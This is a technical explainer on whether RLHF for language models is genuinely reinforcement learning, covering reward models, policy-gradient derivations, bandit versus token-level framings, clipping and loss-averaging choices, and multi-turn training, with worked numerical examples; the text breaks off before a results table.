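# Whether RLHF on language models is really reinforcement learning

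## What RLHF does and what makes a method reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Researchers first tried the idea on control problems and other traditional reinforcement learning (RL) problems, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. They began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it famous.

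RLHF took its optimisers and its name from RL, and practitioners disagree about how well the name fits. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*, in which he wrote, "RL is powerful. RLHF is not." His example of real RL was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played games and trained on a reward for winning them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to the method, grants that the implementation is "very distinct from traditional RL", but he keeps the name and thinks RL has turned out to suit language models well. Karpathy has since become more sceptical of RL for language models in general, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM*.

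### The three stages

In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer says to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one treats the panic as a normal reaction, then suggests a single quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most. Both give much the same advice. Nobody knows how to write a program that computes how much better the warm answer is, but most people could immediately say which they would rather receive, and RLHF needs only that preference.

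Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then runs on into legislation, calendar facts and other scraps of web text. So developers train the model on example prompts with good answers, adjusting its weights to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the example more probable. Lambert says the recipe of the ChatGPT period, which followed OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 10,000 such examples. After this stage the model answers the presentation prompt, but its answer may be either the blunt or the warm one.

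Next comes the reward model. Annotators see both answers and pick one; suppose most pick the warm one. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write y⁺ for the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected:

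P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the warm answer scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that about 73% of choices will go to the warm answer. Training minimises the average, over all the comparisons collected, of

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected answer scores higher. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the learned reward has no natural zero.

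The last stage is policy optimisation. The language model, now called the policy and written π, generates fresh answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights so as to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second penalises drift from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the supervised model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π generates, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as π shifts towards answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves the optimiser less room to increase reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people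 want, and strong enough optimisation will exploit its errors. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the same kind of training, but with an automatic check instead of a reward model. For example, a response to a maths problem might earn 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Human preferences play no part in that reward. Lambert treats RLVR as a separate and newer kind of post-training. The open Tülu 3 recipe applied it to about 10,000 prompts, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then used it at large scale for its R1 reasoning model. Much of the recent evidence about RL algorithms on language models comes from RLVR, and a result obtained with a reliable check may not hold for a learned score that the policy can exploit.

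### The vocabulary and the basic gradient

RL has its own words for the parts of a learning problem. Lambert introduces them with a thermostat that must learn, from complete ignorance, to hold a room at 70°F. Set beside RLHF in its usual single-response form, they line up like this:

| Term | Thermostat | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State: what the learner has to go on | Current room temperature | The prompt |
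| Action | Heater on or off | The whole response |
| Policy: the probability of each action in each state | Rule for switching the heater | The language model |
| Reward | 1 if within 2° of the target, otherwise 0 | The reward model's score |
| What follows the action | The room warms or cools, and the thermostat chooses again | The episode ends; the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| Return: total reward over the episode | Sum over many steps | The single score |

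It is also possible to count each token as an action and the text so far as the state, which changes the bookkeeping considerably.

In classical problems the return usually includes a discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight. RLHF implementations set γ to 1, and Lambert lists this among the differences from standard RL. The difference is weak, because Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting is the simplest way to handle interactions of unbounded length, and that γ can also be 1 in ordinary RL when every trial ends after finitely many steps.

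How does a score on finished text become a change in the weights? The oldest answer is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Leave the KL penalty aside for a moment and fix one prompt x. The expected reward is a sum over every response the model could possibly write:

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

Take the gradient with respect to the weights, and use the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

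The sum has too many terms to compute, but the last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from a few samples. The web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits the update into two factors: the direction in weight space that makes the sampled output more likely, and a number for how good that output was. The method never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person pressing a button.

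A baseline b(x) improves the estimate. It is any number that does not depend on which response came out, and subtracting it costs nothing on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so Σ b(x) ∇π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0. This leaves

∇J = E[ ( r(x, y) − b(x) ) ∇log π(y|x) ]

The bracket, reward minus baseline, estimates the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected. In a simplified case, the model can give only the two answers about the presentation, each with probability one half, and a single adjustable number (the log-odds of the warm answer) governs the choice. With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 and no baseline, the gradient estimate is +0.6 when the warm answer comes up and −0.1 when the blunt one does, for an average of +0.25. With the mean reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the estimate is +0.25 for either answer, so the average is the same but the noise is gone.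 Adding 100 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but without a baseline the estimates become +50.6 and −50.1. They still average +0.25, but it would take a great many samples to see it. A baseline that shifts with the scores removes this problem. Real models have many more than two possible responses, so a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

The same update handles the KL penalty. Subtracting β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) from each response's reward beforehand gives the gradient of the full objective.

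PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used in early RLHF systems, adds a second learned network, the critic, to supply the baseline, and limits how far any one update can move the policy. Group-baseline methods such as RLOO and GRPO drop the critic. They sample several responses to the same prompt and judge each by its reward relative to the others. These methods are all variations on one formula, and Lan's *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO* uses the theorem behind that formula to relate the algorithms now used on language models.

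### What the term covers

Textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward, without being told the right action. Trial-and-error search and delayed reward distinguish it from other machine learning. Reward can be delayed because an action can change the next situation and, through it, every later reward. A chess sacrifice, for example, may bring an advantage only twenty moves later. Textbooks associate delayed reward with the hardest and most interesting cases, but do not require it in every problem.

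The formal version is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the chosen action together determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Bandit problems, named after the slot machine, are easier. In the plain kind, a player faces one set of levers with unknown payouts and tries to find the best. In a contextual bandit, also known as associative search, the payouts vary from round to round, and a visible clue, such as the colour of the machine, indicates which payouts apply. The player must learn a policy, such as pulling one lever when the machine is red and another when it is green, but no pull affects which machine comes next. Textbooks place contextual bandits between the plain bandit and the full RL problem, in which actions influence the next situation as well as the reward.

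On this reading, RLHF is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context and the response is the action. It involves trial and error, but its actions have no consequences for later situations, since in the standard setup the response doesn't affect the next prompt.

Some contrasts people draw between RLHF and "real" RL have less to do with the definition. Lambert notes that a standard RL policy starts from random weights, while RLHF starts from a capable pretrained model. Starting from random weights is common practice in games and simulated control, but the textbook definition allows any amount of prior knowledge at the start. The same goes for the learned reward. RL researchers usually take the reward as a fixed part of the environment, and in RLHF the designer builds it, but during policy optimisation the algorithm receives numbers and works the same way in either case.

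In everyday use, "reinforcement learning" has a looser meaning than in textbooks. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* points out that the loop of acting, learning and repeating describes almost any machine-learning product that a company keeps updating, including a news feed. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that people traditionally associated RL with tree search and approximate dynamic programming, but that in language-model post-training it "takes on a unique character". They show that with binary rewards, as in RLVR, several popular algorithms amount to stochastic gradient ascent on an increasing function of the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly.

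In rejection sampling, the developer samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest as if they were human-written examples. If p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly, the average update is the gradient of p, divided by p, which is the gradient of log p. REINFORCE with the same 0-or-1 reward maximizes p itself. Rejection sampling therefore gives a prompt the model solves 1% of the time 100 times the weight that REINFORCE does, and one it solves half the time twice the weight. Davis and Recht find that GRPO maximizes the arcsine of the square root of p. At least when the reward is a yes or a no, rejection sampling, which most people would call supervised learning, thus differs from REINFORCE, which everybody calls RL, only in how it weights prompts.

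### Three questions under one name

"Reinforcement learning" refers to a class of problems, the methods for solving them, and the research community that studies both. People arguing about whether RLHF is reinforcement learning can easily switch between these meanings, and the answer may be different for each.

RLHF easily fits the formal definition of reinforcement learning, because it can be treated as a contextual bandit, which is an MDP whose episodes last one step. It also fits if each token counts as an action, which makes the episodes longer. Since so many problems fit the definition, we can infer little from the fit about what will work.

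Whether RLHF needs RL's algorithms is an empirical matter. The KL-penalised objective can be stated without them and pursued by other methods, such as rejection sampling or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs with a classification loss. Lambert reports that RL methods "continue to win out" over these simpler tools, but he also says the benefit is hard to quantify and its exact cause is not well known, so this is more a practitioner's judgement than a measurement. RL's algorithms also vary widely in complexity. REINFORCE can be derived in a few lines of calculus, while PPO with a critic uses a good deal of machinery that its designers developed for long sequences of decisions.

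Decades of work on games and robots gave researchers strong intuitions about what makes RL unstable, how useful a critic is and how much deliberate exploration a learner needs. Those intuitions came from problems like CartPole, a standard exercise in which a policy with random initial weights pushes a cart left and right over many steps to keep a pole upright, and each push affects what happens next. RLHF could fully satisfy the definition of RL and these intuitions could still mislead researchers about it. Karpathy's complaint is mostly of this kind, since he warns against expecting from RLHF what RL achieved in Go but does not dispute the formalism.

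This last question has to be settled feature by feature, and five features of classical RL matter most. The first is sequential consequences, since much of the field's machinery exists to handle actions that change what the learner meets next. The second is delayed reward, which is a separate problem because, even in a fixed setting, a single score at the end of a thousand tokens doesn't show which tokens earned it. The third is value estimation, the prediction of future reward from an unfinished episode. It is the classical remedy for delay, but it has to help enough to justify training a critic. The fourth is exploration, which matters to a thermostat that starts out flipping its switch at random. A pretrained model may have much less to discover, because it already gives sensible answers a fair share of its probability. The fifth is fresh sampling, which the REINFORCE formula calls for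 because it averages over the current model's own responses. Only experiments can show how much a model loses when it learns from older responses or from another source's.

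## One decision per response or one per token

A language model writes one token at a time, but people and reward models usually judge the finished response. So the learner's action can be either the whole response or a single token. RLHF researchers use both descriptions, sometimes in the same algorithm. In the simplest case both give the same gradient, but they differ once developers add a critic, a limit on the size of updates or a penalty for each token.

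### The response as the action

The contextual bandit consists of a fixed distribution of prompts x, a policy that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and a reward whose average value is r(x, y). *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) bases its theory of language-model training on this definition. In the paper, the reward can come from a human labeller or an automatic verifier, so the definition covers both RLHF and RLVR.

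A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 available actions, counting only responses of exactly 1,000 tokens. A gambler in front of ten slot machines can pull each lever many times and compare the averages, but a language model will almost never sample the same long response twice. It can learn about one response from another only because the same network weights produce both.

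Machine translation researchers worked on this problem before chatbots made it familiar. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a system that never saw a correct translation. It proposed one translation and received one number measuring how bad it was. The feedback is called "bandit" feedback because the system learns the score of only the translation it proposed, and the prediction is "structured" because the output is a sequence rather than a single label.

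Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, brought the method to neural networks. For each sentence, their model samples a translation, receives a score for it and takes a REINFORCE step. They started from a French-to-English model trained on proceedings of the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a human reference translation, rose by 4.08 points on the news and 5.89 on the talks. No human rated the translations. The training scores were BLEU computed against references hidden from the model, so the feedback was far more consistent than real users' ratings would be, and it was the same kind of measure as the final test.

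That paper already contains much of the later RLHF recipe, including the pretrained starting point, the average-reward baseline and a variant that learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs. RLHF adds a KL penalty and a reward model that stands in for the user. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, sees no marked algorithmic difference between the two.

### The token as the action

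The other framing spreads a single response over many steps. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define the token-level MDP by its states, actions, transitions, rewards and starting distribution. Written out for a prompt x and a response of T tokens, these are:

- State: s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), the prompt and everything written so far.
- Action: a_t = y_t, the next token from the vocabulary.
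- Transition: s_{t+1} is s_t with a_t appended.
- Reward: 0 at every step except the last, which earns R(x, y).
- Start: a prompt from the dataset.

The episode ends when the model emits its end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same reward rule and notes that the resulting objective equals the response-level one.

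This is a valid but unusual MDP. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so all the randomness lies in the policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The transition rule is also known before training starts. An agent learning CartPole must discover by trial how a push moves the pole, whereas we already know that appending "cat" to "the" gives "the cat".

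The states also form a tree, because each state contains its whole history and can be reached by only one path. In chess, different orders of moves can produce the same position, and what a player learns about that position applies however the game got there. Once two text responses differ, they can never reach the same state, so a program that kept a separate table entry for each state could not apply what it learned from one to the other. Any transfer between them has to come from the network's ability to generalise across similar texts.

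*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the transition rule for text doesn't depend on the model's weights and therefore adds nothing to the policy gradient. This advantage isn't unique to text, since CartPole's physics doesn't depend on the policy's weights either. Text does have the advantage that a developer can return to any earlier state exactly, and with little compute, by pasting in a prefix and generating from there. Experiments with partial completions rely on this.

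### Why the gradient is the same

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t|s_t)

Put this into the REINFORCE estimate for the bandit, with a baseline b(x) that depends only on the prompt:

( R(x, y) − b(x) ) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_t ( R(x, y) − b(x) ) ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

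In the token-level MDP, REINFORCE multiplies each token's gradient by the reward still to come from that token onwards, G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T, minus the baseline:

Σ_t ( G_t − b(x) ) ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

If all the reward arrives at the end and there is no discount, every G_t equals R(x, y), so the two expressions are identical for each sampled response, not just on average. The argument doesn't depend on where R comes from, so it applies to both a reward model's score and an automatic check.

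Cai reaches the same conclusion from the general policy gradient theorem, though one step of the derivation is loose. Cai replaces an average over possible next states with a single next state, reasoning that transitions are deterministic, but the next state is certain only once the policy has picked a token. The final formula is still right because it averages over complete responses from the policy.

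Discounting would break the equality. With γ = 0.99, a common default in classical RL control problems, the first token of a 1,000-token response would receive about 0.004% of the final reward, while the last token would receive all of it. Lambert sees no principled reason to favour late tokens when the score applies to the whole text.

To see the equivalence in a small example, suppose the vocabulary is "ha" and "ho", every response has two tokens, and a response earns 1 if it ends in "ha" and 0 otherwise. The first token is "ha" with probability 0.6. The second is "ha" with probability 0.5 after "ha" and 0.25 after "ho". The model has three parameters, each the log-odds of "ha" in one state: θ₀ at the start, θ₁ after "ha" and θ₂ after "ho". If "ha" has probability p in some state, the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to that state's parameter is 1 − p for "ha"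 and −p for "ho".

The average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, which serves as the baseline. For "ha ha", the log-probability is log 0.6 + log 0.5, its gradient is 0.4 for θ₀ and 0.5 for θ₁, and multiplying by the advantage of 0.6 gives 0.24 and 0.30. The other rows work the same way:

| Response | Probability | Reward − 0.4 | θ₀ | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ha ha | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.24 | +0.30 | 0 |
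| ha ho | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.16 | +0.20 | 0 |
| ho ha | 0.1 | +0.6 | −0.36 | 0 | +0.45 |
| ho ho | 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Expected gradient | | | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.075 |

Now count by tokens. An opening "ha" leads to an average reward of 0.5 and an opening "ho" to 0.25, so the gradient for θ₀ is

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.4 × (−0.6) × (0.25 − 0.4) = 0.06

The model reaches the state after "ha" 60% of the time, which gives θ₁ a gradient of

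0.6 × [ 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.4) ] = 0.15

and it reaches the state after "ho" 40% of the time, which gives θ₂

0.4 × [ 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.4) ] = 0.075

These are the numbers in the table's last row. Because "ho ha" earned the reward, the shared gradient from this one sample makes an opening "ho" more likely, even though "ha" is the better way to begin. Only averaging over many responses corrects this.

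### Baselines and KL costs that vary by token

The simplest departure from the bandit is a baseline that depends on the tokens generated so far, such as the one PPO's critic computes at every token. The bandit can't include such a baseline because it has no prefixes. Like a prompt-level baseline, it doesn't change the expected gradient, and *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves this as a lemma.

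In the example, a perfect critic would use 0.5 as the baseline after "ha" and 0.25 after "ho". The estimates for θ₁ change from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.25 in both cases, which removes the noise. The estimates for θ₂ change from 0.45 and 0.10 to about 0.56 and 0.06, which makes them noisier. The expected gradients stay at 0.15 and 0.075. So even an exact prefix baseline can make an estimate noisier, and a learned one adds its own errors.

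Lambert describes how the difference appears in code. An RLOO-style program computes one advantage per response and copies it to every token. If two responses score 3 and 1, their mean is 2, so every token of the better response gets +1 and every token of the worse one gets −1. A program with a critic gives each token its own advantage, which might rise from 0.2 to 1.5 during a good response.

Since log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is a sum over tokens, a developer can also apply the KL penalty either to the whole response or token by token. Suppose a three-token response has a score of 1, β is 0.1, and the tokens' log-ratios are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting the total penalty from the score gives all three tokens a credit of 0.96. If the penalty is applied token by token, and each token's credit includes only the penalties from its own position onwards, the credits are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.98. The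 expected gradient is the same, because the penalties on earlier tokens depend only on the prefix and so act as a baseline.

Early RLHF systems combined the two views. They learned a bandit reward, with one score per response, and then ran PPO with a per-token value function and per-token KL terms. Rafailov and colleagues call this "an interesting contradiction". It is mathematically harmless because a single final reward is a valid reward for the token-level MDP, but the critic has to predict a score from partial responses, which were never scored themselves. Lambert adds that many GRPO implementations put the KL term in the loss, as a separate per-token term, instead of in the reward.

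### Clipping a token or a response

PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. After the first step the model has changed, so the batch now comes from a slightly older policy, π_old. The algorithms correct for this with the ratio of new to old probability, and they limit the ratio so that no batch can push the model too far. For a token with advantage A, the ratio is ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t), and the algorithm maximises

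min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip forces the ratio into the stated range. If A is positive, this quantity stops growing once ρ_t passes 1 + ε, and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If A is negative, the same happens below 1 − ε.

GRPO is a hybrid, since it gives all tokens of a response the same advantage but corrects and clips each token separately. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this as a mismatch and proposes a method, GSPO, with a single ratio per response:

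s = ( ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T )^(1/T)

The T-th root is there because the product of the token ratios varies widely. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is 2.7, so a clipping range that suited short responses would be useless for long ones.

Suppose a good response has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and ε is 0.2 for illustration. GRPO drops the first token from the gradient and keeps the other three. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, 1.11, and keeps all four tokens. When that ratio leaves the clipping range, GSPO drops every token, including those whose probabilities hardly changed.

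*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token-level correction is a first-order approximation to the response-level objective. If we write each ratio as 1 + δ_t, then products such as δ_1 δ_2 are negligible when the δ_t are small, and correcting token by token gives nearly the right gradient. On long texts, the δ_t must be very small. With 100 tokens each 0.1% more likely, the exact response-level weight is 1.105 and the token weights are 1.001, which is close enough. At 1% each, the exact weight is 2.7 and the token weights are 1.01. GSPO's ratio is also 1.01, because it takes the 100th root of the exact weight and so loses the exactness that motivated a response-level weight. In practice, GSPO and the token-level correction differ mainly in how evenly they treat the tokens of a response and in what they discard.

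*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), a paper on RLVR, attributes high variance on long outputs to GRPO's token ratios. *HISPO* (2026) instead criticizes GSPO for treating a whole reasoning trace as one unit, which keeps it from distinguishing the trace's parts. GMPO is a compromise that combines response-level weights with token-level clipping. According to *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), GMPO's developers observed that clipping by token is less aggressive than clipping by response. Lambert describes another alternative, CISPO, which limits the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the gradient.

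An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the importance weights themselves may matter little. It compared a GSPO-style method with and without them on maths problems, and the two training curves mostly overlapped. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its components for each token. Lambert says token ratios become unstable in large models of this kind. Both versions kept response-level clipping, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping is what helps, and it covered only one model and one dataset.

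Much of this dispute arose from RLVR on long reasoning traces. When RLHF trains on shorter conversational answers, the token-level approximation should be more accurate because fewer small changes multiply together.

### Averaging the loss

A batch contains responses of different lengths, and the program must combine their tokens into one loss. Lambert lists three common rules. For a batch of one 5-token and one 10-token response, with a maximum length of 10, they give each token the following weight:

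| Rule | Token in the 5-token response | Token in the 10-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses (standard GRPO) | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Divide each response's sum by the maximum length, then average (Dr. GRPO) | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In both framings, the gradient derived above is a sum over tokens with no division by the response's length. The bandit view therefore doesn't call for averaging within each response, even though it treats each response as one action. Dividing by a fixed maximum length keeps the gradient's direction, and dividing by the number of tokens in the batch rescales all the batch's responses equally. Averaging within each response changes their relative weights, because it divides each one by its own length.

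Averaging within each response matters most for wrong answers. If two responses are equally wrong, each token of the longer one is penalised less, so a model can drift towards long wrong answers even though the reward never favoured length. For correct answers, averaging reinforces each token of a shorter response more strongly. Lambert warns that such biases can lead a model to overthink or to neglect strategies that need many tokens. GSPO has the same problem because its gradient, as written out in *HISPO*, also divides by each response's length.

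Choosing a better formula doesn't always fix the problem, because many programs accumulate gradients over several small batches before they update the weights. Lambert notes that this can reverse the balance between short and long responses. He finds that practitioners often settle on whichever formula gives the most stable numbers.

### The case for each view

The model observes nothing new between tokens, which is the best argument for treating the whole response as a single decision, as in a bandit problem. A chess player sees the opponent's reply, and a CartPole policy receives the pole's new position, but a language model writing a single response receives only the token it has just chosen. If the program fixed its random numbers before the first token, the whole response would be determined before generation began.

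Foster and colleagues call the problem "statistically equivalent to contextual bandits" because its transitions are deterministic and known. "Statistically" refers to how much reward data a learner needs, and the only thing left to estimate is how good each response is. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) see this simplification as the main appeal of the bandit formulation, since it allows simpler methods such as DPO.

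Cai goes further and argues that a full response should be treated as a single action, and that writing RLHF as a token-level MDP makes it look misleadingly like full RL. Cai is right about prompts, which don't depend on anything the model wrote. Within a response, though, early tokens affect the chance of a reward. In the "ha" and "ho" example, a bad opening lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. The bandit description is still correct in that case, but it can't express where the response went wrong.

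The token view matches how the model generates text, and it naturally accommodates rewards that arrive partway, such as a check on each step of a proof. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when researchers use RLHF for control problems, they usually model the reward of an episode as a sum over its steps. The reward model can then learn to assign higher rewards to steps that occur often in preferred episodes. A bandit reward model can't do this directly, although the survey describes a workaround that uses the model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens. The two views are also not fully separate. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO, which was derived as a bandit method, can also be interpreted at the token level.

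Foster and colleagues also give the token view a computational advantage. Their statement of equivalence leaves room for this, because two problems can require the same amount of reward data but very different amounts of computation to find a good response. Their measure of difficulty, coverage, compares how likely a response is under the best policy with how likely it is under the starting model. If the best policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the starting model does, the ratio is 2 for each token but about a million for the whole response. A learner that can only sample complete responses faces the larger ratio. Foster and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions about how the model represents values, exploring step by step can replace the response-level ratio with the token-level one. This is a theorem about simplified models, not a measurement on a trained one,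 but it shows that the tree of prefixes can be useful even when the learner observes nothing new along its branches.

All of this assumes a single response to a single prompt. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that when a user or a tool replies and the model has to continue, even the response-level description becomes a standard MDP, with one step per turn and transitions that the model does not control.

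## Conversations and tool use, where the model's output changes what it sees next

When a user, program or website responds to the model's output, the response becomes part of the model's next input. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as a turn-level MDP. The state s_h is the transcript up to the user's latest message, the action y_h is the model's whole reply, and the next message x_{h+1} comes from a distribution T(· | s_h, y_h). After the last turn, the whole conversation receives a score R.

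The bandit description needs a fixed distribution of prompts, and a conversation has one only at the first turn. After that, the user's next message will probably be a correction if the model's reply misinterpreted the request, or an answer if the reply was a question. The policy therefore affects which inputs it receives later. The transitions are also random, because two users can react differently to the same reply, and nobody can write down the transition function T in advance.

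REINFORCE can handle all this without modification. The log-probability of a conversation is

log p(x_1) + Σ_h log π(y_h | s_h) + Σ_h log T(x_{h+1} | s_h, y_h)

and only the middle sum depends on the model's weights, so the gradient is

∇J = E[ ( R − b(x_1) ) Σ_h ∇log π(y_h | s_h) ]

In code, the user's words and the tool's output are context but add no terms to the loss. *T2SPO* (2026) describes GRPO for agents this way. The algorithm does not require knowledge of T, but R now also varies for reasons outside the model's control, which makes the estimate noisier.

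A conversation also lets the model gather information, which it can't do within a single response. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's intent as a hidden part of the state, which the assistant can only infer from the messages.

### A clarifying question, scored two ways

Suppose a user asks who won the World Cup in 2023. Spain won the women's football tournament that year, Australia won the men's cricket, and South Africa won the men's rugby. The model can either guess football or ask which sport the user means.

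A rater who sees only the next reply gives the guess 0.6, because it looks complete, and the question 0.3, because it contains no answer. If the model chooses each reply half the time, the baseline is 0.45. The advantages are then +0.15 for guessing and −0.15 for asking, so training makes the model guess more.

The conversation now runs until the assistant's second reply. The model earns a reward of 1 if the user ends up with the right answer, minus 0.1 if the user had to answer a question or 0.2 if the user had to correct a mistake. If the model assumes the user meant football, it is right for half of users. Another quarter correct it and then get the right answer, and the last quarter give up. If the model asks what the user meant, 90% of users reply and get the right answer, while 10% leave.

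Guess: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.70

Ask: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81

The baseline is now 0.755, and the advantages are −0.055 for guessing and +0.055 for asking, so training makes the model ask more.

With the other numbers unchanged, guessing is better than asking if more than about 68% of users meant football. It is also better if only 75% of users answer the question, since asking then scores 0.675. A rater could still judge single replies correctly by giving each one its expected final score, known in RL as its Q-value, but that would require predicting both the user's reaction and the model's next reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that real raters can hardly tell whether a direct answer or a request for details is better without seeing how the conversation continues.

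In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous search queries, then applied DPO to pairs of candidate questions. In one version, a reward model trained on single-turn preferences chose the better question of each pair. In the other, simulated users answered both questions, and the one that led more of them to the answer they wanted was preferred. Answer F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was higher with the second method: 32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 against 29.5 for Gemma.

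Part of that gain may come from the labels, because the second method checked answers against a human-written key that the reward model didn't have. A third method also used the key and simulated the next turn, but ranked questions by how probable they made the correct answers. It scored 27.2 on Llama 2, below the reward model. Deciding when to ask was harder still. Models that could choose between asking and answering asked about 60% of the time and reached an F1 of only 24 to 29, though they needed fewer turns.

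### Training on whole conversations

Standard RLHF turns a dialogue into a bandit problem by treating everything up to the last user message in a recorded conversation as the prompt and scoring the next reply. Gao and colleagues point out that developers commonly use multi-turn preference datasets this way. This method ignores the reply's effect on later turns. It also trains the model on histories that another model helped to write, whereas in use the model must continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and test inputs covariate shift.

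Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, addresses both problems. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that point the program generates two different replies, y and y′, and continues each conversation to its end. A reward model scores both finished conversations, and the difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two Q-values. The new policy π is then fitted by least squares so that

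(1/η) [ log( π(y|s) / π_old(y|s) ) − log( π(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s) ) ] ≈ R − R′

where η sets the size of the update. In the World Cup example, asking leads guessing by 0.11 on average, so with η = 1 a perfect fit would raise the log-odds of asking by 0.11. No critic is needed, because the program can return to any point in the conversation and try another reply.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B as the assistant, Llama-3.1-70B as the user and a learned reward model, so they are RLHF rather than RLVR. Four of the runs share the same regression loss and together separate the two problems. The table gives their win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over five turns:

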